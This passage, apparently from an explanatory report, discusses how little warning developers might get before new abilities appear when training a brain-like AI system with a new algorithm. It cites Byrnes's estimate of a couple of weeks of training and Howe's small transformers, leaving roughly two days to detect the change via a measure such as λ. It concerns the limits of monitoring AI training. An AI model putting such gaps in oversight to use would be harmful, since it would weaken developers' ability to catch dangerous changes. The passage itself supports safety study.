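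A new learning algorithm would probably give the least warning, because developers would have no earlier runs from which to learn which mechanisms come before which abilities. A general measure such as λ might still show that something was changing. Byrnes expects that training a brain-like system could take a couple of weeks. Even if the system gave as much warning as Howe's small transformers, its developers would have about two days to find out what the change was.
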